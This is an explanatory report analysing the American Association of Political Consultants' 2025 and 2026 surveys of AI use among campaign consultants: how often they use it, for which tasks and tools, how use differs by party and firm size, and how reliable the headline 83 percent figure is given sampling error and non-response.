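# The 2026 survey of AI use among American political consultants

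## The survey and the trade it describes

In March 2026 the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the trade association for people who advise and supply election campaigns in the United States, surveyed 213 of its members about artificial intelligence. Eighty-three percent said they used AI tools for work at least a few times a week, up from 59 percent in the spring of 2025, when the association first asked the question. Both figures come from AAPC's slide deck of the results, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026).

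The questionnaire offered six levels of personal use, from several times a day down to never. The 83 percent counted as weekly users chose one of the top three (several times a day, once a day or a few times a week), while daily use includes only the top two. The next level down was a few times a month. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Use Among Political Consultants is Booming* (2026) describes the 83 percent as using AI "at least once a week", which is slightly broader than the answers counted, because the questionnaire had no option for exactly once a week.

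The question also set no minimum for what counts as use. One consultant interviewed for AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025), the deck from the first survey, said they used ChatGPT "for little things all the time", such as making an important email sound better. Another had Claude write computer code. Both could truthfully report the same frequency of use. The tools that respondents named most often in 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are all generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video on request.

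### What political consultants do

Political consultants sell skills that a candidate needs intensely for some months and then hardly at all until the next election. Their clients are candidates, party committees, outside groups that spend money to help or defeat a candidate, and organisations campaigning on an issue or a ballot measure (a proposal that voters decide directly). Most consultants work for candidates of only one party.

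The work divides into specialties. A general consultant plans the strategy and oversees the other specialists. Pollsters measure what voters think. Media consultants write and produce the advertisements, and media buyers buy airtime or online space for them. Other firms design direct mail, raise money, telephone and text voters, manage voter data, or search an opponent's record for damaging material, which the trade calls opposition research. Many people do several of these jobs. In the 2026 survey, 44 percent of respondents did general consulting, 41 percent digital work, 31 percent media buying, 26 percent data and analytics, 23 percent survey research, 11 percent fundraising and 6 percent opposition research.

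The firms are mostly small. Thirty-seven percent of the 2026 respondents worked alone or in a firm of at most five people, while 27 percent worked in firms of 26 or more, and 57 percent were owners or partners. Many of them can therefore decide to use AI on their own, without an IT department or a procurement process. More consultants work on down-ballot races than on presidential ones. When AAPC asked in 2025 which contests people had worked on the year before, 75 percent named state legislative races, 67 percent the US House, 64 percent local or municipal races, and 40 percent the presidency.

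Modern political consulting dates from the 1960s, when candidates began to hire independent specialists for work that the parties had largely done themselves. Campaigns & Elections' *How the Business of Politics Became a Multi-Billion-Dollar Industry* traces the new techniques that followed. In the 1970s, direct-mail consultants still had to persuade campaigns that mail worked. Presidential campaign websites arrived in 1996, George W. Bush's campaign targeted church groups with tailored appeals in 2004, and Barack Obama's campaign built its much-admired digital operation in 2008. Campaigns, committees and outside groups spent nearly $16 billion in the 2024 election cycle, according to a count the magazine cites from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. Much of that money passes through consultants to broadcasters, printers and online platforms, so the total measures the size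 of the consultants' market, not their earnings.

Political consulting follows the electoral calendar. Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate in November of every even-numbered year, and a president in every other one of those elections. Consultants call the two years leading up to each vote a cycle. Work increases through the election year and drops sharply after November, which leaves consultants time in the following months to pitch to new clients and learn new tools. One consultant interviewed in 2025 described taking up Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude in earnest only after the 2024 cycle.

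The timing of the two surveys may explain part of the rise from 59 to 83 percent. The first took place about six months after a presidential election, in one of the quietest stretches of the cycle, and the second about eight months before the midterms, during primary season. Consultants with more emails, scripts and proposals to write have more occasions to use AI, regardless of any change in the tools or in opinions about them. The surveys can't show how much of the increase comes from workload, because they measured how often people used AI, not the share of their work they used it for.

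### The association

Joseph Napolitan and F. Clifton White founded the AAPC in 1969. Napolitan had worked on the presidential campaigns of the Democrats John F. Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Hubert Humphrey, and White had helped the Republican Barry Goldwater win his party's nomination in 1964. The association has stayed bipartisan. Its *Board Of Directors* page lists separate groups of Democratic and Republican directors. The current president, Kyle Roberts, buys media for Republican candidates, and the previous one, Larry Huynh, is a Democratic digital strategist. The 2026 survey sample was also balanced, with 45 percent Democrats, 45 percent Republicans and 11 percent independents or non-partisans.

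Membership has grown quickly. According to Campaigns & Elections, the association had a handful of members at its founding and around 600 by the mid-1980s. It claimed over 1,800 in a November 2024 event notice, AAPC's *Join Us at the 2024 Election Post-Mortem* (2024), and more than 2,100 in an October 2025 press release, AAPC (2025). The page for its March 2026 conference, AAPC's *pollie conference 2026*, has the same figure, so it is the best available number for the time of the second survey.

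That number is larger than the pool the 213 respondents came from, because it counts members worldwide and the survey covered only those based in the United States. It also includes people few would call consultants, since the association admits professors, lobbyists, congressional staffers and companies that sell services to campaigns. Membership is voluntary, so a survey of members leaves out consultants who never joined.

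Members get training, contacts and a chance to win awards. The best known are the Pollie Awards for political advertising and campaign work, which the association presents at its annual conference, the Pollies. It also runs the Campaign Excellence Awards, the 40 Under 40 Awards and the Trailblazer Awards. More than 1,000 people from over 500 organisations attended the 2025 conference; 55 percent were consultants and 30 percent were suppliers of campaign tools and technology. The 2026 programme included a session on applying AI to field work, research and persuasion.

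Every AAPC member must sign the association's code of ethics each year. They pledge, among other things, to refrain from false or misleading attacks on an opponent, to document their criticisms accurately and to keep their clients' confidences. The board's ethics committee hears complaints only against active members. In May 2023 the association declared that the code also forbids deepfakes. Because of the confidentiality pledge, a consultant who used AI on a particular campaign may not be free to say so under their own name, so much of what outsiders know has to come from anonymous surveys and unattributed interviews.

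The association has reasons to want AI to look both widespread and in need of professional guidance, though this doesn't make its survey percentages wrong. It lobbies on AI rules, and the contact person for both survey decks is Julie Sweet, its director of advocacy and industry relations. Its October 2025 press release introduced a guide to state deepfake laws by citing the first survey's finding that 86 percent of respondents had tried AI. The full guide is available only to members.

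### Two surveys, ten months apart

The first survey ran online from April 22 to May 4, 2025. The AAPC hired two polling firms to conduct it, 3D Strategic Research and Normington Petts. Jill Normington, a partner at Normington Petts, polls for Democratic candidates and sits on the association's board. Two hundred people completed the questionnaire, including 131 current members and 61 lapsed members. The pollsters also interviewed 15 current members over Zoom, about half of them before the survey opened and the rest after it closed. The deck is dated May 20. The association presented the findings that month at its conference in Colorado Springs, according to its member newsletter, *Inside Pollies 25* (2025).

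*AAPC Member Views on Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a two-page summary from the association's research arm, the AAPC Foundation, covers the 2025 survey, although it calls the project the "2024 AI Member Survey". Its fieldwork dates are April 22 to May 4, 2025, and it has the same sample of 200 people and 15 interviewees and the same headline figures of 59 percent weekly and 34 percent daily use. The year in the title refers to the 2024 election cycle, which some of the questions asked about. There have therefore been two surveys, not three. The summary lists Microsoft as the study's sponsor. Microsoft makes Copilot, one of the AI tools listed in the questionnaire.

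For the second survey, conducted from March 7 to 15, 2026, the association kept 3D Strategic Research and replaced Normington Petts with Promark Research. Members again received emails and text messages with a personal link to the questionnaire. The association describes the 213 respondents as members and gives no separate count of lapsed ones, so the two samples may differ in how many people have looser ties to the association.

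The results became public within days. The deck is dated March 18, and a stored copy of the file dates from March 25, the middle day of that year's Pollies conference on Amelia Island, Florida. The press coverage also fits a release that week. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, published on April 14, cited a survey from "last month" in which 64 percent of Republican consultants used AI daily, compared with 49 percent of Democratic ones. Campaigns & Elections, the trade's own magazine, presented the survey as new in a full article. An older article in the same magazine, *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds*, is easily mistaken for that coverage but reports the 2025 results. The 83 percent figure describes the trade in the second week of March 2026, before the bulk of the midterm campaign.

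### Terms and kinds of evidence

Agentic AI means tools that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction; the 2026 questionnaire gave browsing the web and managing files as examples. A deepfake is realistic AI-made sound or video of a person saying or doing something they did not. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the US Senate in Georgia, released one in November 2025 in which the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. An AI disclaimer is a notice in an advertisement that AI was used to create or alter it.

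The AAPC gives a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points for 2026, meaning that chance in drawing a random sample would usually shift the result by no more than that. This margin does not include non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. If members who like AI were more likely to open an invitation to a survey about AI, the result would be too high.

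Surveys of consultants record what people say they do, which is the only practical way to learn about private work such as drafting a memo, but they depend on memory, candour and who chooses to reply. Interviews explain how a tool fits into a job and why someone stopped using it, though each study can cover only a handful of people. Campaign spending records show payments that someone was legally required to report, so they miss free accounts and subscriptions that a consulting firm pays for out of its own fees. Counts of AI-made advertisements cover only what reached the public, and they depend on the counter's ability to recognise AI in a finished advertisement. Opinion polls record what voters say they would accept. Researchers need an experiment to find out whether an AI-written message or a disclaimer changes anyone's mind. They show different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare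 the answers, usually within minutes and without the competing messages of a real campaign.

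## What the consultants reported about their use of AI

Almost all of the growth in weekly use came at the top of the scale. The share of respondents who used AI several times a day rose from 23 percent in 2025 to 48 percent in 2026, while the share who used it a few times a week barely moved. AAPC gives these answers for the two years:

| How often respondents personally used AI for work | 2025 | 2026 |
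|---|---|---|
| Multiple times per day | 23% | 48% |
| Once a day | 11% | 8% |
| A few times per week | 25% | 26% |
| A few times per month | 13% | 8% |
| Less often | 15% | 5% |
| Never | 13% | 3% |
| **Daily use** (top two answers) | 34% | 57% |
| **Weekly use** (top three answers) | 59% | 83% |

The table omits a few "don't know" answers. Because of rounding, the 2026 totals are a point higher than the sum of their parts. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Use Among Political Consultants is Booming. Here’s How* (2026) puts the rise in several-times-a-day use at 57 percent, but the share more than doubled, from 23 to 48 percent.

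About six respondents in the 2026 sample never used AI, down from about 26 in 2025. Most of the 2025 non-users said that they didn't know how to use the tools or felt uncomfortable with them, according to the AAPC Foundation.

The two surveys didn't track individuals, so they can't show how each person's use changed. Some former non-users may have become heavy users within ten months. It seems more likely that many people increased their use by a smaller amount, with those who used AI a few times a week in 2025 moving to several times a day, and more occasional users moving to a few times a week.

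In 2025 the pollsters also asked how often other people in the respondent's firm used AI. Reported use was a little higher than the respondents' own, at 39 percent daily and 62 percent weekly, and 8 percent didn't know. A group of colleagues is more likely than one person to include a heavy user, so the difference doesn't mean that the respondents lagged behind their firms. The 2026 deck has no matching figure.

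### What they use it for

Both questionnaires asked for the most valuable ways AI had helped respondents in their work. The 2025 questionnaire also asked where AI had the greatest opportunity to improve how campaigns operate. The last column of this table, from the 2025 AAPC deck, gives the answers to that question.

| Task | Most valuable, 2025 | Most valuable, 2026 | Greatest opportunity, 2025 |
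|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting proposals, presentations or internal client materials | 32% | 38% | 20% |
| Summarising or analysing research, news or transcripts | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Brainstorming for message or strategy | 27% | 34% | 15% |
| Automating internal workflows and repetitive tasks | 23% | 28% | 21% |
| Writing copy for emails, texts or fundraising appeals | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Writing or refining ad scripts, talking points or speeches | 22% | 19% | 12% |
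| Generating creative content such as videos and graphics | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| Coding or building tools, models or workflows | 15% | 13% | 19% |

Use of AI for summarising grew most, by 13 points, and it was also the area in which respondents had seen the most promise a year earlier. It suits their work because a campaign collects far more text than anyone has time to read, from opponents' speeches to transcripts of interviews with voters, and a consultant who doubts a summary can check the original. Among the other areas that looked promising in 2025, creative content gained only four points and coding lost two.

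The fall in the share of respondents who named copywriting as a most valuable use of AI, from 26 to 20 percent, may have more to do with who answered than with disappointment in the results. Eighteen percent of the 2025 sample worked in fundraising, compared with 11 percent in 2026, and the share working in direct mail fell from 30 to 24 percent, so fewer respondents had appeals to write. Respondents also gave only about two answers each, so a consultant could use AI for every fundraising email and still name research summaries and client proposals as the most valuable uses.

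Most of the leading tasks produce material for the consultant or the client that voters never see. *AI, Voter Trends & 2024 Surprises* (2025), AAPC's own account of the first survey, describes consultants short of time who use AI to draft slide decks, summarise transcripts and organise research. It reports that only a minority saw a benefit for ads or social media posts. That minority was still small in 2026.

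Even fewer respondents named uses closer to the voter in 2025. Nine percent named lower production costs, for example from avoiding a video shoot, 6 percent named voter targeting, and 5 percent named better or faster polling. Respondents expected more from production savings and targeting, each of which 19 percent chose as one of the greatest opportunities. The 2026 deck covers only the eight tasks in the table, so it doesn't show whether those expectations were met.

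Some of the 15 people interviewed in 2025 described this work in more detail. One used ChatGPT almost every day to do research, prepare the kind of points they would make on television and come up with material for polls. Another had to work through 10, 20 or 30 bad ideas before reaching a good one, and valued ChatGPT because it would "crank out 30 bad ideas in 5 minutes".

### From single questions to automated work

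Unlike its predecessor, the 2026 survey asked how extensively respondents used AI in their work, and they could choose more than one answer. Seventy-five percent said they used AI for standalone tasks, such as asking a chatbot a question or generating a single piece of content. Forty-three percent said AI was an integrated part of their daily workflow across multiple tasks, 31 percent said they used custom-built tools or automated workflows tailored to their work, and 11 percent said AI was a core component of the services their firm delivers to clients. AAPC groups the 56 percent who chose at least one of the last three answers under "any advanced use".

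Some of the use described as "advanced" is fairly basic. A consultant who has ChatGPT tidy up emails, summarise the news and draft a memo can truthfully say that AI is integrated into their day across multiple tasks, although each task is an ordinary exchange with a chatbot. The 31 percent with custom tools or automated workflows are a better measure of technical ambition. An automated workflow might transcribe every client call, summarise it and file the notes without anyone having to ask. Even some of these setups may be simple, because only 9 percent of respondents named an AI system custom-built for political use when they listed their tools. Many of the others in the 31 percent had probably adapted a general product, for example by saving a set of instructions in it.

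Weekly use ranged from standalone tasks to advanced use. Eighty-three percent of respondents used AI every week, but at most 56 percent reported any advanced use. Therefore, at least 27 percent of respondents, or about a third of the weekly users, used AI every week without reporting anything beyond standalone tasks.

Seventy-nine percent of daily AI users reported some advanced use, compared with 26 percent of everyone else. The two groups were almost equally likely to use AI for standalone tasks (73 percent of daily users and 77 percent of the rest), so daily users seem to have added advanced uses to the simple ones.

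Most respondents had not used agentic AI as of March 2026. Thirteen percent actively used such tools in their work, and another 26 percent had experimented with them, which could mean only brief use. Forty percent had heard of agents but not used one, and 18 percent weren't familiar with them. Fifty-three percent of daily AI users had tried an agent, compared with 20 percent of other respondents.

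The answers about specific products suggest that agents may have been somewhat more common than this. Twenty-one percent of respondents named Claude Code and 10 percent named Codex, which are both coding agents that write programs, run them and correct errors with little supervision. Some people who named these products may not think of them as agents. Others may have been reporting a colleague's use, since the tools question asked about "you or your firm", at least in its 2025 wording.

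### The tools and how firms pay for them

ChatGPT was the most widely used product in both years, but it didn't grow. The expansion went to its competitors.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 76% | 74% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini (Google) | 28% | 51% | 48% | 56% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 10% | 42% | 45% | 34% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 19% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
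| Claude Code (Anthropic) | not listed | 21% | 19% | 22% |
| Grok (xAI) | 5% | 17% | 5% | 25% |
| Canva's Magic Tools | 21% | 16% | 16% | 17% |
| NotebookLM (Google) | not listed | 11% | 16% | 6% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | not listed | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Custom-built political AI | 12% | 9% | 3% | 14% |

Between 2025 and 2026, Claude's share quadrupled and Gemini's nearly doubled while ChatGPT's stayed level, so consultants were mostly adding tools to the one they already had. Of the seven products that appear in both years, respondents named an average of about 1.7 in 2025 and about 2.3 in 2026.

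Products for making pictures, video and sound are mostly missing from the 2026 results. In 2025, 11 percent of respondents named Adobe Firefly and 11 percent named DALL-E, both image generators. Nine percent named Sora, a video generator, and 6 percent named ElevenLabs, which produces synthetic voices. The 2026 deck shows none of these, and the only product it lists that people use mainly for visual work is Canva, a graphic design service. The survey is a poor guide to how many consultants make AI advertisements.

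Eighty-two percent of respondents said their firm paid for AI in 2026, and 8 percent used only free versions. Individual subscriptions were the most common, at 61 percent. Thirty-three percent had enterprise-level or custom tools, so about one in eight firms must have had both. An enterprise contract covers a whole staff and usually gives the firm more control over what happens to its data, which matters because consultants handle voter files, unpublished polls and confidential information about candidates. Forty percent of daily users reported having enterprise tools, compared with 24 percent of non-daily users.

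### Large firms and small ones

In its overview of the results, AAPC describes an "emerging gap" between power users and people who treat AI as a chatbot, and says firm size plays a role. The association's Julie Sweet and host Eric Wilson discussed why larger firms are pulling ahead on agentic tools, and what the gap means for small consultancies before the 2028 election, in Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect*. The figures partly support this account.

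| Share of respondents in 2026, by size of firm | 1–5 staff | 6–25 staff | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for enterprise or custom tools | 14% | 33% | 61% |
| Firm pays for individual subscriptions | 76% | 60% | 42% |
| Firm uses only free versions | 18% | 4% | 2% |
| Has used agentic AI | 33% | 37% | 49% |
| Reports any advanced use | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| Expects to use AI significantly more in the midterms than in 2024 | 44% | 49% | 72% |

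The gap between large and small firms is by far the widest in enterprise tools. Much of that gap is expected, because a consultant who works alone has no staff to put on an enterprise contract and can get the same underlying model with a personal subscription, as most of the small firms did. How people use the tools is a better comparison, and the differences there are smaller. Respondents from the largest firms were 16 percentage points more likely than those from the smallest to have used an agent, but only seven points more likely to report any advanced use. The smallest-firm group had about 80 people and the largest-firm group about 60, too few for a seven-point difference to mean much.

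The case for a widening gap rests more on expectations. Seventy-two percent of respondents at the largest firms planned to increase their use of AI significantly for the midterms, compared with 44 percent at the smallest. In 2025, the AAPC Foundation similarly found that people at larger firms were more optimistic about AI's future value than those at small ones. Experienced consultants were also more optimistic than newcomers.

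### Republicans and Democrats

In 2026, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic consultants reported using AI daily, up from 44 and 28 percent in 2025. The gap between the parties was almost as wide as before, but the Democratic share grew faster in relative terms, by about three quarters compared with a little under half for Republicans. Daily use among Democrats in 2026 was higher than it had been among Republicans ten months earlier.

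Axios reported that many Democratic operatives worry about the risks AI poses to privacy and to their jobs. Larry Huynh, the AAPC's former president, told the outlet that many Democrats use AI but that he doesn't see the same scepticism among Republicans. Axios concluded that Democrats have been much slower to adopt the technology. The survey suggests a more modest difference, at least in consultants' own work, with 52 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans reporting some advanced use. The published results don't show whether party itself accounts for the difference, because AAPC doesn't compare Republicans and Democrats who have the same specialty or work in firms of the same size.

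Republican and Democratic consultants also used different products. A quarter of Republicans used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, compared with 5 percent of Democrats. Republicans were twice as likely to use Copilot, and 14 percent of them had a custom political tool, compared with 3 percent of Democrats. Democrats preferred ChatGPT, Claude and NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents that the user uploads.

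Party policy seems to have had little influence on which AI products Democratic consultants used. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini, which an official told Axios integrates well with the committee's existing tools. The rule did not bind the independent consultants in the survey, and the Democrats among them were more likely than the Republicans to use ChatGPT and Claude and less likely to use Gemini.

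### Whether they think it works

In 2026, 35 percent of respondents said AI had been very effective in improving their work, 50 percent said it had been somewhat effective, and 11 percent said it had not been effective. The year before, the figures were 24, 46 and 14 percent.

The share of respondents who found AI at least somewhat effective rose from 70 percent in 2025 to 85 percent in 2026, in large part because more people had tried it. In 2025, 17 percent didn't use AI or had no opinion, compared with only about 4 percent in 2026. Among those who gave a rating, the share who found AI effective rose from about 83 to 89 percent, and the share who found it very effective rose from about 29 to 36 percent. These increases are smaller than those in the published percentages. Respondents also decided for themselves what "effective" meant, which could have been hours saved, better writing or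 a contract won. The survey measured none of these.

Eighty-five percent of the consultants said AI had been effective in their own work, but only 37 percent thought its role in campaigns over the past year had been mostly positive. Forty percent called it neutral or mixed, and 18 percent mostly negative. In 2025, when the question was about the 2024 election, 24 percent said positive and 18 percent negative.

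Consultants became more divided about the future. The share expecting AI to have a positive impact on campaigns and consulting rose from 33 to 43 percent, while the share expecting a negative impact rose from 28 to 32 percent. The middle group shrank from 35 to 23 percent. Campaigns & Elections presented these answers as growing optimism and left out the increase in negative answers.

Among daily users in 2026, those who saw AI's role over the past year as positive outnumbered those who saw it as negative by 36 percentage points, while among everyone else negative views led by five. AAPC writes that "increased usage is driving more positive perceptions", and the AAPC Foundation had argued the year before that hands-on familiarity reduces fear. But people who already like AI are also more likely to use it every day, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

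The Democratic results are hard to reconcile with the association's explanation. Daily use among Democrats rose by 21 points in ten months, but their overall view of AI's role in campaigns barely changed. Positive answers rose from 13 to 21 percent and negative answers from 25 to 31 percent, so the negative lead narrowed only from 12 points to 10. Among Republicans, daily use rose by a similar amount, but the positive lead grew from 33 points to 49. If using AI made people optimistic about its role in politics, the effect should have appeared in both parties.

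Seventy-six percent of the consultants said AI had played a significant or moderate role in campaigns over the past year, compared with 52 percent who said so about the 2024 election. The share who called its role very significant rose from 9 to 20 percent.

Fifty-three percent of the consultants said they would use AI significantly more in the 2026 midterms than in the 2024 cycle, and 32 percent said somewhat more. Part of that increase had already happened by the time they answered, because many of them had hardly begun using AI in the 2024 cycle. Sixty-eight percent of daily users expected a significant increase, compared with 34 percent of other consultants. Sixty percent of Republicans expected one, compared with 43 percent of Democrats.

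### Obstacles and clients

Accuracy was the most common problem in both years. In 2026, 66 percent of respondents had encountered difficulties with the accuracy or reliability of AI output, up slightly from 62 percent. The tools had improved, but people who use a chatbot several times a day have more chances to notice mistakes. An interviewee in 2025 gave the example of ChatGPT making up facts or news articles when a consultant uses it to write content or analyse data.

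Data privacy and security came next, at 52 percent. This answer is new in the 2026 results, so there is no earlier figure. Ethical concerns such as bias or misinformation rose from 44 to 49 percent, and legal or regulatory concerns from 26 to 28 percent. Difficulty fitting AI into existing workflows fell from 29 to 23 percent, as one would expect after another year of using the tools. Only 13 percent cited cost, perhaps because an individual subscription is cheap compared with a consulting business's other expenses.

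Twenty percent of respondents said that clients or members of their own team resisted the use of AI, about the same as in 2025. Twenty-six percent said that clients were sceptical of work produced by AI, and 17 percent had concerns about how using AI fitted with a campaign's message. For instance, a candidate who attacks technology companies may not want to be seen using their products to write speeches.

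Clients had begun to ask about AI. Twelve percent of respondents said that most of their clients had asked in the past year, and 44 percent said that some had. Another 31 percent expected clients to ask, and 8 percent did not.

Eight percent of respondents said most of their clients actively wanted them to use AI, 23 percent said most were open to it but had questions or concerns, 10 percent said most were sceptical or resistant, and 13 percent said most were indifferent and cared about results rather than methods. Campaigns & Elections treats the 8 percent as a share of the consultants whose clients had asked about AI. But the four figures add up to 54 percent, close to the 56 percent of respondents whose clients had asked, so they are more likely shares of the whole sample. In that case, about one in seven of the consultants whose clients had asked said most wanted it, and about two in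 five said most were open to it with reservations.

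## How reliable the 83 percent is

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the jump from 59 to 83 percent in weekly use. It is harder to tell how accurately the members who answered reported their AI use, and how closely they resemble the members who didn't answer.

### What chance could explain

AAPC's margin of error of 6.7 percentage points comes from the standard formula for a random sample, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, which means that if pollsters drew many random samples and calculated a range this way for each, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true share.

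The margin is largest when p is 50 percent, where the formula simplifies to 0.98 divided by the square root of n. With 213 respondents, that is 6.7 points. Pollsters usually publish this largest value so that one number covers every question. At 83 percent, the margin is about 5 points, so the range is 78 to 88 percent.

A change between two surveys has a wider margin of error than a single result, because chance affects both surveys. For the 24-point rise in weekly use, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41/200 + 0.83 × 0.17/213), or about 8.5 points. If weekly use had stayed the same, the chance of two random samples of this size differing by at least 24 points would be less than one in a million.

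The same method gives these approximate ranges for other results. AAPC publishes each subgroup's size only as a percentage, so the numbers of people used for the last three rows are estimates.

| Result | Estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly use, 2026 | 83% | 78% to 88% |
| Daily use, 2026 | 57% | 50% to 64% |
| Rise in weekly use since 2025 | 24 points | 15 to 33 points |
| Rise in daily use since 2025 | 23 points | 14 to 32 points |
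| Republican lead over Democrats in daily use, 2026 | 15 points | 1 to 29 points |
| Lead of largest firms over smallest in having used an agent | 16 points | 0 to 33 points |
| Lead of largest firms over smallest in expecting to use AI significantly more | 28 points | 12 to 44 points |

The party gap is so uncertain because it is based on only about 96 Democrats and 96 Republicans. On its own, the 2026 survey is consistent with anything from almost no Republican lead to a very large one. But the 2025 survey found a similar lead of 16 points. Averaging the two gives a lead of about 15 points, with a range of roughly 5 to 25, so a larger share of Republicans than Democrats probably does use AI daily. That calculation treats the samples as independent, although some members probably answered both surveys. The surveys can't show whether the gap is closing, because the margin of error on the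 change is about 20 points.

Several smaller changes could easily be chance. A result near 50 percent has to move by almost 10 points between the two surveys to exceed what chance would usually produce. Of the eight tasks that respondents could name as a most valuable use of AI, only summarising moved by more than its margin. The fall in copywriting was within its margin, as were the rises in reported accuracy problems and in negative expectations for the future. Claude's growth, however, is far larger than chance would produce.

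### Why the stated margin is too small

All of these ranges depend on the answers coming from a random sample of members, but members decided for themselves whether to respond. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016), the professional body for American pollsters, warns that surveys rarely meet the conditions for the simple formula, and that the resulting margin is too small in many, if not most, surveys of people or households. It adds that no such margin covers the error from people who don't respond.

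AAPC sent each member a personal link, which is much better than running an open online poll because it makes it hard for outsiders to take part or for one person to answer repeatedly. However, AAPC doesn't report whether it invited all of its US members or a random selection. If it invited all of them, the margin of error describes a random draw that never took place. If it invited a random selection, the final sample was still less random because some members didn't respond.

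AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, adopted in April 2021 and in force at the time of the survey, require pollsters to state whether they selected their sample at random. If they did, they must report the sampling error. If they did not, they may publish a measure of precision only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. AAPC published a margin of error but did not state whether its sample was random, and it described no model.

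AAPOR has since made the rules stricter. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), amended in June, requires pollsters who don't calculate precision for a non-random sample to explain how the selection method may affect their conclusions. They must also state if they left the data unweighted.

AAPOR has gone further in the past, calling a margin of sampling error for an opt-in or self-identified sample misleading. The pollster Gary Langer (2026) quoted that view in a talk at AAPOR's conference in May 2026. The criticism applies only partly to the AAPC survey, which drew on a membership list rather than a panel of volunteers recruited online.

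Some respondents may also work at the same firm. Colleagues are likely to have similar habits because they share software and rules about using it, so surveying two of them provides less information than surveying two people from different firms. AAPC doesn't report how many firms the 213 respondents came from. If this overlap increased the variance of the results by half, the margin of error around 83 percent would grow from about 5 points to about 6.

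### The members who did not answer

AAPC gives no response rate, but it says it has more than 2,100 members worldwide, which implies that about one in ten took part, or somewhat more among those based in the United States. A rate this low is not unusual for a trade association. NAR, the association of American real estate agents, generally sends its surveys to 50,000 randomly chosen members and regards a 5 percent response rate as standard. Random selection keeps the association from favouring particular members, but the results still come only from those who choose to reply.

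A low response rate doesn't bias a survey's results if the people who answer resemble the ones who don't. Bias is more likely when the subject attracts some people more than others. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) lists a topic's importance to a person among the influences on whether that person takes part.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey of 960 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, under the title "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". The researchers tried to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, but 85 percent of the participants had used ChatGPT, a higher share than among American adults generally. The researchers suspect that the title attracted people familiar with AI and that Prolific's users know more about technology than most people,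 but they couldn't separate the two effects. Similarly, AAPC's equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans don't guarantee a representative share of AI users.

The AAPC decks don't include the text of the invitation, so readers can't tell whether members knew the subject before they opened the link. People who strongly dislike AI might also have wanted to answer. One Republican who rarely used AI wrote in the 2026 survey that unregulated use could destroy "the remaining credibility in our industry". Members with no opinion and no experience of AI had less reason to reply.

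Random recruitment can reduce this problem. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that studies trends in AI, polled 2,021 American adults in early March 2026 using a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by drawing home addresses at random. People join the panel to answer surveys in general, so their interest in AI has little effect on whether they join. No comparable panel of political consultants is known to exist. AAPC could get part of the benefit by surveying a few hundred randomly chosen members, telephoning those who don't reply, and checking whether they use AI less than those who do.

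Even without such a check, we can calculate that "most members use AI weekly" would be false only if weekly use among non-respondents were below about 46 percent, some 37 points lower than among respondents. About 177 of the 213 respondents were weekly users. If the membership is 2,100, a majority is at least 1,051 people, so at least 874 of the 1,887 members who didn't answer would also have to be weekly users. The threshold depends little on the exact number of US members; if there were 1,500, it would be about 45 percent.

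| Weekly use among members who did not answer | Weekly use in the whole membership |
|---|---|
| 83% | 83% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 59% | 61% |
| 46% | 50% |
| 30% | 35% |

If the non-respondents in 2026 used AI at the same rate as the 2025 respondents had, the true figure would be about 61 percent. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that most consultants use AI than that more than eight in ten do.

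The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters publish a "total margin of error" that covers both chance and all other errors. When the response rate is low, that margin is very wide unless the pollster assumes something about the non-respondents. Without any assumption, weekly AI use among the 2,100 members could be anywhere from 8 percent, if no non-respondent used AI weekly, to 98 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the width of the range shows how much the 83 percent estimate depends on assuming that non-respondents are similar to respondents.

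Non-response is less likely to have distorted the rise since 2025 than the 83 percent itself. If AI users were over-represented by the same amount in both surveys, say 10 points, both percentages would be too high but the difference between them would be correct. Non-response could create a false rise only if AI users were more over-represented in 2026 than in 2025. That could have happened to some extent, since AI was a more familiar subject by then, but it would have to explain a very large change in ten months.

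### Changes in who answered

The 2025 sample included 131 current members, 61 people whose membership had lapsed, and eight whom AAPC didn't classify. If lapsed members used AI less, perhaps because they had retired or left campaign work, surveying only current members in 2026 would raise the percentage even if no one's habits had changed.

This could explain the whole rise only if 83 percent of current members already used AI weekly in 2025. That would be about 109 of the 131 current members. The full sample had only about 118 weekly users, so just nine of the 69 people not listed as current, or 13 percent, would have used AI weekly. AAPC hasn't published separate results for lapsed members, but such a low rate is hard to believe among people who had recently belonged to the same association.

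A smaller difference is plausible and would explain part of the rise. If the 69 were 15 points less likely than current members to use AI weekly, the 2025 rate among current members would have been about 64 percent, and the rise to 2026 would have been 19 points instead of 24. If they were 30 points less likely, the rise would have been about 14 points. This correction may be unnecessary, because the 2026 AAPC deck also describes the 2025 respondents simply as "members", so its 2026 sample may include lapsed members too.

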